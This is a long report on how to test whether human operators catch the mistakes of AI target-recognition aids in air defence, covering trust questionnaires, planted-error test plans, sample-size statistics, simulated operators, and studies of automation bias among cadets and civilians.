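### Questionnaires and interviews

Testers often measure workload with NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which operators rate six factors, including mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Operators fill it in after the task, so their ratings may not reflect twenty frantic seconds in an otherwise quiet hour. A low rating may also be a bad sign if the job feels easy because the operator has stopped checking the AI's labels.

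Testers can instead measure spare capacity by giving the operator a second task, such as answering radio calls, and timing the answers. DoD's manual also calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments" of operators, which might include heart rate and eye movements. But a fast pulse can come from fear, heat or running as well as from mental effort. The manual's list of measures describes workload as how much work the system can handle, so a programme could report that measure without checking whether the operator was overloaded.

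*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) describes TOAST, a trust questionnaire from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon. Porter and Fealing explain that researchers could previously judge trust only by watching whether people relied on a system. TOAST's nine items cover how well users think they understand the system and how well they think it performs. Separating the two is useful because an operator who rates performance high and understanding low has little basis for knowing when to stop trusting the system. The score records users' beliefs, so testers have to compare it with the system's real performance to tell whether those beliefs are too high or too low.

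Researchers at a US Army laboratory thought that general questionnaires like this miss what is particular about trusting a weapon in battle, so they wrote their own survey with advice from experienced soldiers. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how they collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top war game to live firing. Among other things, they asked whether soldiers would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy" for jobs such as providing covering fire and avoiding friendly fire.

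The researchers then applied factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways, to the responses from three of the events. One group was about whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another about whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third about how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because its questions were positive about trust but counted negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not clearly measure trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. Since even a specialist laboratory had this trouble, a survey that a programme office writes the week before a trial probably deserves little weight.

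Interviews can reveal why an operator did something. In their guide, McDermott and colleagues outline a 90-minute interview, with about 30 minutes for background and 60 for the partnership between person and machine. They suggest asking about specific events, because people tend to describe their work in vague terms. The guide is for interviews that inform a design, but the same technique suits a debriefing after a test.

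People also invent tidy reasons for their actions afterwards, and a junior operator may not want to criticise a system in front of a superior. The Army researchers partly avoided these problems by spending a month with soldiers before, during and after exercises, and recording what people said and did at the time. The researchers attached audio recorders to commanders and operators, and body cameras to operators' uniforms. This produces a lot of material, and the team was still working through it when the paper came out.

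### Linking the data to one outcome

These methods produce records of behaviour, ratings, and people's own explanations. Under the framework, testers should tie all three to the same mission outcome. Otherwise, readers of a test report might learn that operators caught 80% of wrong labels, found the workload moderate and liked the display, but still not know what to fix.

Suppose the testers look only at the ten cases in which someone approved a shot at a friendly helicopter. In eight of them, the operator had just one object to deal with and rated the workload as low. In the debriefings, seven of those eight operators said they thought the software had the list of friendly flights. They weren't overloaded, and the base could solve much of the problem by loading the list or by telling operators clearly that the software doesn't have it. To find this out, the testers need to attach each rating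 and comment to a particular engagement, rather than wait to give a single questionnaire at the end of the week.

If its measures aren't linked to the mission, a programme may also improve a number that doesn't matter. For example, operators can approve faster by checking less. CNAS (2025), an American defence think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. It recommends revising the measures as the system's design and planned use change.

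### Who takes part and what they face

The operators in a test should have the same background and training as the people who will use the system. Trials can easily attract unusually experienced or keen people. At one of the Army's six events, a demonstration of drones that drop munitions, all ten soldiers had extensive experience with autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Their opinions may be useful to an engineer, but they can't show how a newly trained private would cope.

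Some of these sessions should happen early. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) tells planners to have actual operators run through complete scenarios in a controlled environment during developmental testing, to collect data on the interface and reduce the risk of problems in operational tests. Early sessions can also improve later ones. The Army team built a virtual test using terrain and scenarios from its table-top game, along with mistakes that people and machines had made in the game and in field exercises.

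A test also needs stress and faults. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes "failure path testing", in which testers deliberately cause problems such as invalid inputs, incorrect user actions, slow networks and crashes. They check whether the system recovers or at least fails safely, and whether its error messages are understandable. Engineers can automate much of this, but only testing with an operator in the middle of a raid can show whether the messages are understandable under those conditions.

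Unplanned faults also occur. One of the Army's live-fire exercises ended when all three drones broke. In another, an armed four-legged robot malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers could complete a round of practice with it. Mezzacappa and colleagues treat the broken drones as important evidence about trust. This seems right, since soldiers who have seen a weapon break may reasonably leave it behind next time.

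The last ingredient is free play, in which the operators and an opposing force do what they like within safety limits. Operators may ignore the software, switch it off or find a new use for it. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built for static targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use successfully against moving vehicles. An operator at the base might similarly start using the drone-labelling software to judge whether a vehicle on the road is hostile, a task the software wasn't trained for.

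Free play is good at finding surprises but bad at comparing designs, because no two runs are alike. Scripted runs allow fair comparisons but contain only the problems that testers thought of. A sensible programme uses both and turns the surprises from free play into scripted cases for the next round.

### A test plan for a target-recognition aid

Suppose the base is about to get a new version of the labelling software. The testers recruit 24 operators from ordinary air-defence units and give them the standard course. (The numbers in this plan are only illustrative.) Each operator works one session with the software and one without it. Half use the software first, so that practice doesn't favour either arrangement.

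The operators watch recorded approaches and have 30 seconds to approve or refuse a shot at each object. The recordings show objects arriving by day and by night, alone or in groups of five. Some sessions take place at the end of a night shift.

The first part of the plan compares the operators alone, the software alone and the two together. It includes only the mistakes the software makes on its own, because adding others would let the testers set the software's score. The developers never see the recordings used in this part. DoD's manual requires an independent test dataset of this kind, which shares no items with the data the developers used.

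For the software alone, a "hostile" label counts as a shot. Here is one possible result for 100 objects, of which 40 are hostile drones and 60 are friendly or harmless:

| | Hostile drones engaged (of 40) | Friendly or harmless objects engaged (of 60) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 30 | 1 | 89 |
| Software alone | 36 | 3 | 93 |
| Operators with software | 35 | 2 | 93 |

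With the software, operators make more correct decisions than they do alone, and they stop five more drones. They also fire at twice as many friendly or harmless objects. Someone has to decide whether that is an acceptable trade, and should do so before the test, because afterwards there will be pressure to excuse whatever result came out. In this plan the commander has ruled that the software must not increase wrong shots, so it fails. (The testers would also have to show that the difference between one and two wasn't luck.)

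The second part uses planted errors, because the model's natural errors may not include the cases that worry the commander most. Testers relabel a friendly helicopter as hostile, label a drone as a bird, or freeze the labels while the camera picture keeps moving. They copy the kinds of mistakes the model made in laboratory tests and give them realistic confidence figures, since operators would catch absurd mistakes too easily. About one label in ten is wrong, which is close to the natural rate, because operators would soon stop believing any of the labels if half were wrong.

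| What testers measure | How they measure it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong shots | Log of the first part | More with the software than without it |
| Wrong "hostile" labels | Log of planted errors | Operators reject fewer than 9 in 10 within 30 seconds |
| Drones labelled harmless | Show the same drones to operators who have no software | Operators with the software engage fewer of them |
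| Calibrated trust | Compare responses to right and wrong labels by day and at night | Operators reject a smaller share of wrong labels at night |
| Situational awareness | Freeze the simulation and ask where the helicopters are | More wrong answers with the software than without it |
| Response to a fault | Freeze the labels during a raid | More than 1 in 10 operators take over 10 seconds to notice |
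| Workload, trust ratings and interviews | Collect after each raid and link to the log | No failure mark; they help to explain the other results |

The limits apply to each condition separately, because an average can hide poor results in one condition. Suppose operators reject 95% of the wrong "hostile" labels in ordinary conditions but only 60% during night raids. If night raids make up a tenth of the trials, the overall figure is still 91.5%, and the software would pass on that average.

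After the second part, the testers tell the operators which errors they planted. Otherwise the operators may go back to their units with a false idea of how the software fails.

The third part is free play at a real site, with simulated weapons, real helicopters and an opposing team that flies drones, because recorded approaches can't react to what the operator does. The Army's force-on-force exercises are a possible model. They lasted three weeks, by day and at night. One platoon filled in trust questionnaires before and after training, and after each of two stages of missions.

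A failed test doesn't have to end the project. If the software fails only at night, the base could use it by day while the developers work on the problem, provided operators actually switch it off at dusk.

### Testing after fielding

Test results go out of date as developers retrain the software and operators develop habits and shortcuts. People who no longer identify drones by eye may also lose the skill. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that if a system keeps learning while in use, a test shows only how it performed at the time.

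DoD's manual requires a plan for monitoring changes in the design or the environment that might call for more testing. It also tells testers to support timely detection of data drift (incoming data no longer resembling the data a model learned from) and a return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. These are mainly checks on the software. If operators who used to spend 15 seconds checking each label now approve in 3, a simple log of response times would show the change, but a drift detector would not.

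The National Academies describe how some developers of automated vehicles improve their model with data saved from moments when the AI and the driver disagree. The base could do the same with every label an operator rejects. This would be cheap and useful, but it would miss the most dangerous cases, in which the operator accepts a wrong label. A remote base may also lack the bandwidth to send its recordings back.

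The base therefore needs repeat tests as well as logs. Every few months, operators could spend an hour in a simulator with a new set of planted errors, then work for a while without the software to check that they can still do the job. After an update, testers could run the same session with the old and new versions. Some measures may need work before units can use them routinely. Helmer and colleagues report that one member of the Seoul panel said traditional tools such as eye tracking and self-reports need adapting for systems already in service.

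### Newer proposals and unproven measures

Singh and Szajnfarber want testers to treat the arrangement between the human and the AI as part of what they are testing. They classify arrangements by whose action is necessary to finish the task and by when the human can act, which may be before the AI's action is final, while the AI is operating, or only afterwards. A test report should state both.

They also propose using simulated testbeds to find out which arrangements still work when conditions change. Because real operators have limited time, simulations could help testers choose which combinations of arrangement and conditions to test with them.

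The simulated humans in the minefield study follow invented rules. Trials with crews could replace those rules with measurements, such as how much longer operators spend on each label after they catch a mistake. Researchers would then have to check the simulation's predictions against new trials.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body, has a working group on a standard for testing human-AI systems. According to HFES's *Proposed Standard*, the standard should cover types of human-AI error, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, and testing throughout the system's life. The page gives only an outline, so testers can't yet use it to decide which measures to trust.

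The Department of Defense guidebook describes the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature", and warns that reaction time and accuracy may not capture how people perform in complex situations. It also leaves out decision aids that don't physically act, so it wouldn't cover labelling software that only advised the operator. The research behind the measures is also limited. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, most of which took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to the real world.

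Some measures need more validation than others. A log of accepted and rejected labels records the behaviour itself, so the main doubt is whether people would behave the same way in combat. Memory probes have a clear right answer, but the usual method only works in a simulator. Heart rate is probably least informative in combat, where everyone's is high. Studies of military-affiliated and civilian participants give TOAST some support, but a sensible pattern of answers doesn't prove that the scores predict what soldiers will do in combat. To test that, researchers would have to collect scores before a deployment and compare them with logs of how the same soldiers used the system during it.

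## How many operators and trials does a convincing test need?

The number depends on what the test has to prove. A test with twenty operators may be enough to show that a display confuses people, but it can't show that a gun crew will almost never shoot down a friendly helicopter. Testers usually get tens of people at best, and Helmer and colleagues knew of no demonstrated way around the shortage. DoD's manual on operational testing tells testers to define what makes a test adequate. Its examples are about the dataset, such as how closely the data match the operational environment.

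### A formula for the team's accuracy

Three rates give a simple estimate of how often a person and an AI reach the right answer together:

team accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

Here a is the AI's accuracy, o is the share of its correct outputs that the person overrides, and c is the share of its wrong outputs that the person corrects. The first term covers correct outputs that the person leaves alone, and the second covers wrong outputs that the person corrects.

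The override and correction rates below are invented to show how a team using the 95% reliable AI in the Seoul panel's example could perform worse than a team using the 90% reliable one.

| | More accurate AI | Less accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy (a) | 95% | 90% |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden (o) | 5% | 1% |
| Wrong outputs corrected (c) | 10% | 70% |
| Team accuracy | 90.8% | 96.1% |

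The operator makes the more accurate AI's results worse. The more accurate an AI is, the smaller the share of its correct outputs an operator can mistakenly override without making the results worse overall. An AI that is 95% accurate produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so an operator who overrides 5% of the correct outputs has to correct 95% of the wrong ones to make up for it. With a 99% accurate AI, an operator who overrides 1% of the correct outputs has to correct 99% of the wrong ones.

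The formula counts every mistake equally, although shooting down a helicopter is worse than most misses. It also assumes that overriding a wrong output produces the right answer, which is true with only two labels, but an operator choosing among five may pick another wrong one. And it treats o and c as fixed, although people may catch fewer of an aid's mistakes when it is more accurate, as in the letter-search experiment by Matzen and colleagues. Testers therefore can't measure o and c with this year's model and change only the accuracy to predict results with next year's.

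Noticing a mistake doesn't count towards c unless the person also corrects it. In *EduPanel* (2026), a non-military study, experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, but rarely revised their own ratings. The assumptions about the operator in the right-hand column may therefore be optimistic.

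### What a clean record proves

Suppose 30 operators at the base each see one wrong label, and all 30 reject it. The true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, because operators who fail 9.5% of the time have a 5% chance of getting through 30 independent trials without a failure. If testers see no failures in n trials, the highest failure rate they can't rule out with 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

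*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this limit for small medical studies, which have the same problem. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, testers need 299 trials without a failure. If they run only 100, there is a 37% chance that a fault with that failure rate won't appear.

A strict test can also reject a good system. A system with a true failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% limit, has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. STAT T&E COE (2013), a military centre for test statistics, criticised a popular rule for reliability tests on similar grounds, because it sets the confidence level without accounting for power, which here means the chance that an acceptable system passes. Testers can raise that chance by running more trials and allowing one failure. A plan of 473 trials with at most one failure also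 rules out a 1% failure rate, and it raises the good system's chance of passing from 55% to 76%.

Comparing two small rates takes even more trials. In the invented test plan from the previous section, operators fired at one friendly or harmless object in 60 without the software and at two in 60 with it. If those were the true rates, testers would need roughly 1,400 such objects in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, assuming independent trials.

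Testers can learn more from each trial by recording a time or a distance as well as pass or fail. If thirty operators all cancel a bad shot in about 12 seconds, that is better evidence that crews can meet a 30-second limit than if all thirty take 28 seconds.

### Repeated trials by the same people

Few programmes can find 299 operators, so the obvious answer is to have each operator do many trials. But an operator who thinks the software knows about friendly flights will probably make the same mistake again and again. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

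design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of trials per person, and r is the correlation between one person's results. When r is 0, two trials by the same person are no more alike than two by different people, and when r is 1, each person gets the same result every time. The first trial adds 1 to the design effect, and each further trial by the same person adds r. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would provide roughly the same information.

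With 20 operators, 15 trials each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8, so the 300 trials give about as much information as 79 independent trials. If operators catch 80% of wrong labels on average, a correlation of 0.2 means their personal rates have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points.

| Operators | Trials each | Total trials | Worth about this many independent trials |
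|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 300 | 79 |
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 88 |
| 40 | 15 | 600 | 158 |
| 76 | 15 | 1,140 | 300 |

Doubling the number of operators helps far more than doubling the trials each one does. At this correlation, 20 operators can never provide more information than 100 independent trials, no matter how many trials each one does.

Most such correlations fall between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, although the range is very wide. That guidance is for studies of students in groups, so testers should estimate the figure for operators in a pilot trial. At a correlation of 0.05, the same 300 trials would provide about as much information as 176 independent trials. Ignoring the correlation generally makes confidence intervals too narrow, a problem that *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*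 describes in medical surveys.

The design effect is an approximation. It assumes that every operator does the same number of trials and that any two trials by one person are equally correlated, which ignores practice and fatigue. It is especially rough for rare failures. If all 300 trials were completed without failure, using 79 in the earlier formula would give an upper limit of 3.7%, while a standard model in which each operator has a personal failure rate gives about 2.2% for the same correlation. Both are well above the 1.0% that 300 independent trials would give. Testers would also have to get the correlation from elsewhere, because a record with no failures contains no information about it.

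If all 20 operators watch the same 15 recordings, the test covers only 15 situations. Adding more operators who watch those recordings doesn't increase that number.

Testing the same operators repeatedly is more useful for comparisons. Wang and Hu (2026) point out in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* that correlation among one person's results can make a single rate less certain but a difference between two conditions more certain. An unusually careful operator will tend to be careful both with and without the software, so much of the effect of that carefulness cancels out in the comparison. Testing twenty operators both ways may therefore show whether the software helps but leave the failure rate itself quite uncertain.

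### Planting extra errors

A good AI makes few mistakes, so most trials don't help measure how well people correct them. If the base's software is 95% accurate, about 15 of 300 labels will be wrong. If the operators correct 12 of those, the measured correction rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%, even before accounting for repeated trials. Testers could make half the labels wrong, which would give the operators 150 errors to correct.

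How often automation fails affects how operators monitor it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that after about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting failures if the automation's reliability stayed constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they did it well in both conditions. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. In two of the three versions of the task, more people caught the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than when it came in the last 10. A short test with many errors, taken by operators with no other task, will therefore probably overstate how well they catch errors in real use.

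Planted errors may also raise the rate of wrong overrides. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people missed fewer of the items they were looking for, but raised more false alarms, as those items became more common. If the same is true of AI errors, a test with many of them would overstate both c and o.

In an invented example, operators in a test full of planted errors correct 80% of the AI's wrong labels and override 4% of its correct ones. In service, they correct 50% and override 1%. For a 95% accurate AI, the test rates predict a team accuracy of 95.2%, while the service rates give 96.6%. Although the predicted team accuracy is slightly too low, the test seriously underestimates how many errors operators miss. Of the 50 wrong labels in every 1,000, they miss 25 in service instead of the predicted 10.

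The kinds of error planted in a test matter as well as their number. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for rare letters and mixed in extra trials that always contained a target, followed by feedback. In one experiment, this raised the detection rate on the ordinary trials from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant change in false alarms. In another, the students looked for two letters, and when only one appeared in the extra trials, detection of the other didn't improve. If the base's testers plant only helicopters labelled as drones, the results may not apply to drones labelled as birds.

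The score also depends on how obvious the planted errors are, so a programme could get a good result by planting obvious ones. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of the planted errors that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four.

None of these studies gives a factor for converting the share of errors operators catch in a test full of errors into the share they would catch in normal service. Testers can partly check the difference by giving some operators long sessions with errors at the natural rate. Each operator will face few errors, but if operators catch a far smaller share than in the main test, the main result isn't safe to use.

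### Simulators and simulated operators

A simulator lets testers stage a raid that would be too dangerous or expensive to fly. DoD's manual requires validation of the simulations used in an evaluation, with a focus on how faithfully they represent the system and its environment. Operators could still behave unrealistically in a validated simulator because they know that no helicopter will crash. Each run also takes up a real person's time, so a simulator increases the variety of cases testers can cover much more than the number of operators they can test.

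Simulated operators would remove that limit. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to develop "digital twins" of teams of people and AI in its *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* programme. One of the programme's projects ran about 700 simulations of teams with two digital humans and one AI agent, in settings such as search and rescue, according to FAIS Lab's *VirT-Lab Project* (2025). But 700 runs of one model may be more like 700 trials by one person than single trials by 700 people. A related project, *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), compared its simulated teams with real teams of three on a rescue task. It built the simulated members from participants' average traits, which removes some of the differences between people that a test needs to capture.

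In comparisons so far, language models have matched real people poorly. Wang and Hu had language models imitate people who saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up, which is close to what an operator does with a label. The best model's rates of reliance were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance varied between subjects such as law and mathematics were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no variation would have been off by only 4.6.

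Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who dealt with an AI customer-service agent. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to real users, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while groups of real people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulated users were too cooperative, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas real people pushed back. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulated users than with real ones. A simulated gun operator with the same habits would misrepresent how people correct a machine.

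Simulations can also mislead testers about which features of a system matter. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 2,000 simulated conversations, including job negotiations, and repeated the set-up with 290 people. In the simulations, the user's personality and the AI's design mattered about equally. With real people, the AI's design mattered much more, especially whether it revealed its reasoning.

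Some evidence points the other way. Cohen and colleagues cite a study that repeated 156 psychology experiments with language models in place of people and reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects. But the effects were two to three times as large as in people. If testers planned a trial around an effect twice its true size, they would recruit only about a quarter of the operators they needed.

These studies mostly used models that are now old. The open models that Wang and Hu tested were fairly small, and the main results from Zhou and colleagues cover models up to GPT-5.1. Newer models may imitate people better, although Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models weren't reliably better at it.

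The evidence for crews is thinner. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) used language models to simulate nuclear control-room teams and checked them against two real accidents for face validity, meaning that the behaviour looked plausible. Those accidents are among the best documented in the industry, so accounts of them were probably in the models' training data. Face validity is also a much easier test than predicting what a new crew will do.

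Simulated operators can still help testers choose what to try with real people, which is the narrower use Singh and Szajnfarber have in mind. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly recommends using simulated teams between tests of the AI alone and studies with people. Testers shouldn't count simulated trials as real ones.

### Stopping early

In sequential testing, testers check results as they arrive and stop once the evidence meets a rule set beforehand. This saves the most time on bad systems. Under the plan that requires 299 clean trials, a system that passes needs all 299, but one that fails 5% of the time will have its first failure after 20 trials on average, and the test can end there.

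Testers have to set the rule for passing in advance. If they start again after each failure and stop at the first run of 299 trials without one, even a system with a 1% failure rate will pass eventually, because it has about a 5% chance on each attempt. Engineers may fix a fault between attempts, which is a good reason to test again, but then the earlier trials tested a different system.

The mathematics of sequential testing is well established for independent trials. Trials with people need extra care, because a test that stops early might include only the first three operators. It makes sense to give every operator a few trials before anyone looks at the results, and to set a minimum number of operators as well as trials.

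### Evidence from use in the field

Operators of a system in service can make more decisions in a month, under real conditions, than a test programme collects in a year. But it is hard to find out which decisions were right. For example, if an operator decides not to fire and the object flies away, nobody may ever learn what it was.

Airports test screeners during real work by planting threats, so the correct answers are known. Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag and gives the screener feedback immediately after a detection. Supervisors use the results to monitor screeners, who must take more training if they fall below a monthly standard. A navy could similarly add false circles to sonar scans, provided the software removed them before anyone sent out a vehicle to investigate. The base couldn't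 safely put a false "hostile" label on a real helicopter while the gun was live, so it would have to plant errors in training sessions.

Field evidence also loses value when engineers retrain the model. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) says they then need regression testing, which checks that what worked before still works.

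To test the operators as well, testers could run both versions on stored recordings and find the objects that the two versions label differently. If the labels differ for 40 of 10,000 objects, it is far better to use a short session to show operators those 40, mixed with some ordinary cases, than to show them 40 chosen at random.

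## Do operators catch the machine's mistakes?

Operators catch some mistakes, and they seem to do much better when they can check the machine's answer against the evidence. In some experiments a small minority followed wrong advice, while in others most people deferred to the machine whenever its answer differed from theirs. Most of the participants were civilians or cadets, so the results don't apply directly to trained crews.

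Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice from the machine, such as by firing at a friendly helicopter that the software labels hostile. In an error of omission, the operator does nothing because the machine gave no alert. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgement. An averse operator at the invented base would hold fire on a correctly labelled drone and let it through.

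### Serving personnel and cadets

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close copy of an AI system used in military targeting. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage. This is the opposite of the usual fear that people will approve whatever targeting software suggests.

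The personnel's aversion to the AI is some reassurance that they don't obey it blindly, but it doesn't show that they were good at spotting its mistakes. People who distrust all of a machine's suggestions will reject many good ones along with many bad ones. A reader's comment under the blog post says the experiments compared the AI with human analysts. If so, the aversion may mean that personnel held the AI to a stricter standard than a colleague. The correct answer is also hard to determine, because a decision to strike depends partly on how much harm to civilians the person will accept.

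Mistakes are easier to count in aircraft identification because each aircraft is either friendly or hostile. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The researchers then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, describing the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

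The researchers' statistical model estimates that, in the easier rounds, the cadets followed the AI's advice 8.3% of the time when it was wrong, and the public 18.2%. As a share of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%.

The two groups differed in skill as well as military training. In the practice rounds the cadets got 77% right and the public 52%, which is barely better than guessing because there were only two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice. But the gap in following wrong advice remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, so skill at the task probably isn't the whole explanation. The model also included how much people knew about AI, which made no significant difference to whether they followed wrong advice. This weakens the suggestion by Kahn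 and colleagues that West Point's teaching about AI may have protected the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion the far bigger problem. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's own answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have had AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. If matching rounds were included, a cadet who answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves, not because they distrusted the machine.

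The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had been through extensive testing (8.5%) as when they said it was still being tested (4.6%). The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. It is reasonable to consider test results, but the descriptions in this experiment gave no information about how often the advice was right. Operators who behave like these cadets would rely too much on software whose testers had overstated its accuracy.

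Advice can also change people's minds when there is no mistake to catch. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in command-and-control exercises. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Their assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answers. The robot swayed 49% of its partners and the human 48%. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their original answer.

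Some cadets might have changed their answers just because someone kept asking, since no group answered three times without advice. But the robot doesn't seem to have had any special authority over them. If the same is true of other advisers, an armed force that worries about officers deferring to AI should also worry about them deferring to human staff.

Surveys of officers' trust in AI are weaker evidence, because they don't test whether an officer would notice an error such as a wrong grid reference in a plan. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more for strategic decisions if it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise and left humans some control. International oversight also increased their trust.

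Catching mistakes matters with language models, which armed forces are trying out as planning advisers. Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used one in several planning exercises, according to War on the Rocks. Military Strategy Magazine reports that experiments with Army staff officers found that language models lacked reliable calculation, real geographical reasoning and dependable long-term memory. Newer models may well do better. One impossible river crossing in a fluent plan is harder for an officer to spot than a wrong label on a picture, because the mistake could be in many more places. To learn how often officers find such errors, researchers would have to plant some in plans and count how many the officers catch.

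### Civilians and random advice

The most alarming figures come from tests on civilians. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone war, run first with 135 undergraduates and then with 423 American adults online. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, some with a symbol for enemies and some with a symbol for civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol. They said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and either fired a missile or withdrew.

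The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the students changed 58% of their identifications and the online group changed 67%. Accuracy in those trials fell from 72% to 54% for the students and from 65% to 41% for the online group. The robot had told them beforehand that it could be wrong. The researchers had also shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so they would take the task seriously.

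These students had almost nothing to check the robot against, because the symbol was no longer visible and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. Their confidence in their first answers averaged 55 out of 100. It averaged 66 when they kept their answer after the robot disagreed, and 49 when they gave way.

Taking advice when unsure is often sensible. If the robot had been right 95% of the time and the students had deferred to it in the same 58% of disagreements, their accuracy would have risen from 72% to about 85%. Deferring every time would have raised it further. The experiment shows that people will defer to a machine that has given them no evidence of its skill, but not that they defer too much to an accurate one.

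In the easier rounds of the aircraft task, by contrast, people could see enough of the aircraft to compare it with a guide, and even the civilians followed wrong advice less than a fifth of the time. The tasks and participants differ in other ways too, but the chance to check probably explains much of the gap. For the base, a sharp camera picture next to the label may therefore help more than telling the operator to be sceptical.

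The civilians in that comparison came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants changed 23% of their answers after hearing advice. They did so more often when the task was harder and less often if they had done well in practice.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers when the adviser was an AI. They had a 25% chance of doing so, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. However, these figures don't show how often people were wrong to change their answers, so the best-informed group may have been well calibrated or just stubborn. The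 estimate for that group is also less certain because few people scored near the top of the scale.

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently. Later results from West Point suggest there was reason to expect a difference. Trained crews are better at the job, so they should need the advice less and notice more often when it's wrong. But they also work tired, under orders and with a machine they have used for months, conditions that an online survey doesn't reproduce. Even the sonar operators, who were trained and had the scan in front of them, accepted about a quarter of the aid's wrong circles.

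### What happens as the machine does more

Operators who leave more of the work to a machine tend to do better until it fails. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with an expert system that later broke down. Those with poorer situational awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and awareness was worse when the system had been making the decisions. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled many experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made it worse when the automation failed.

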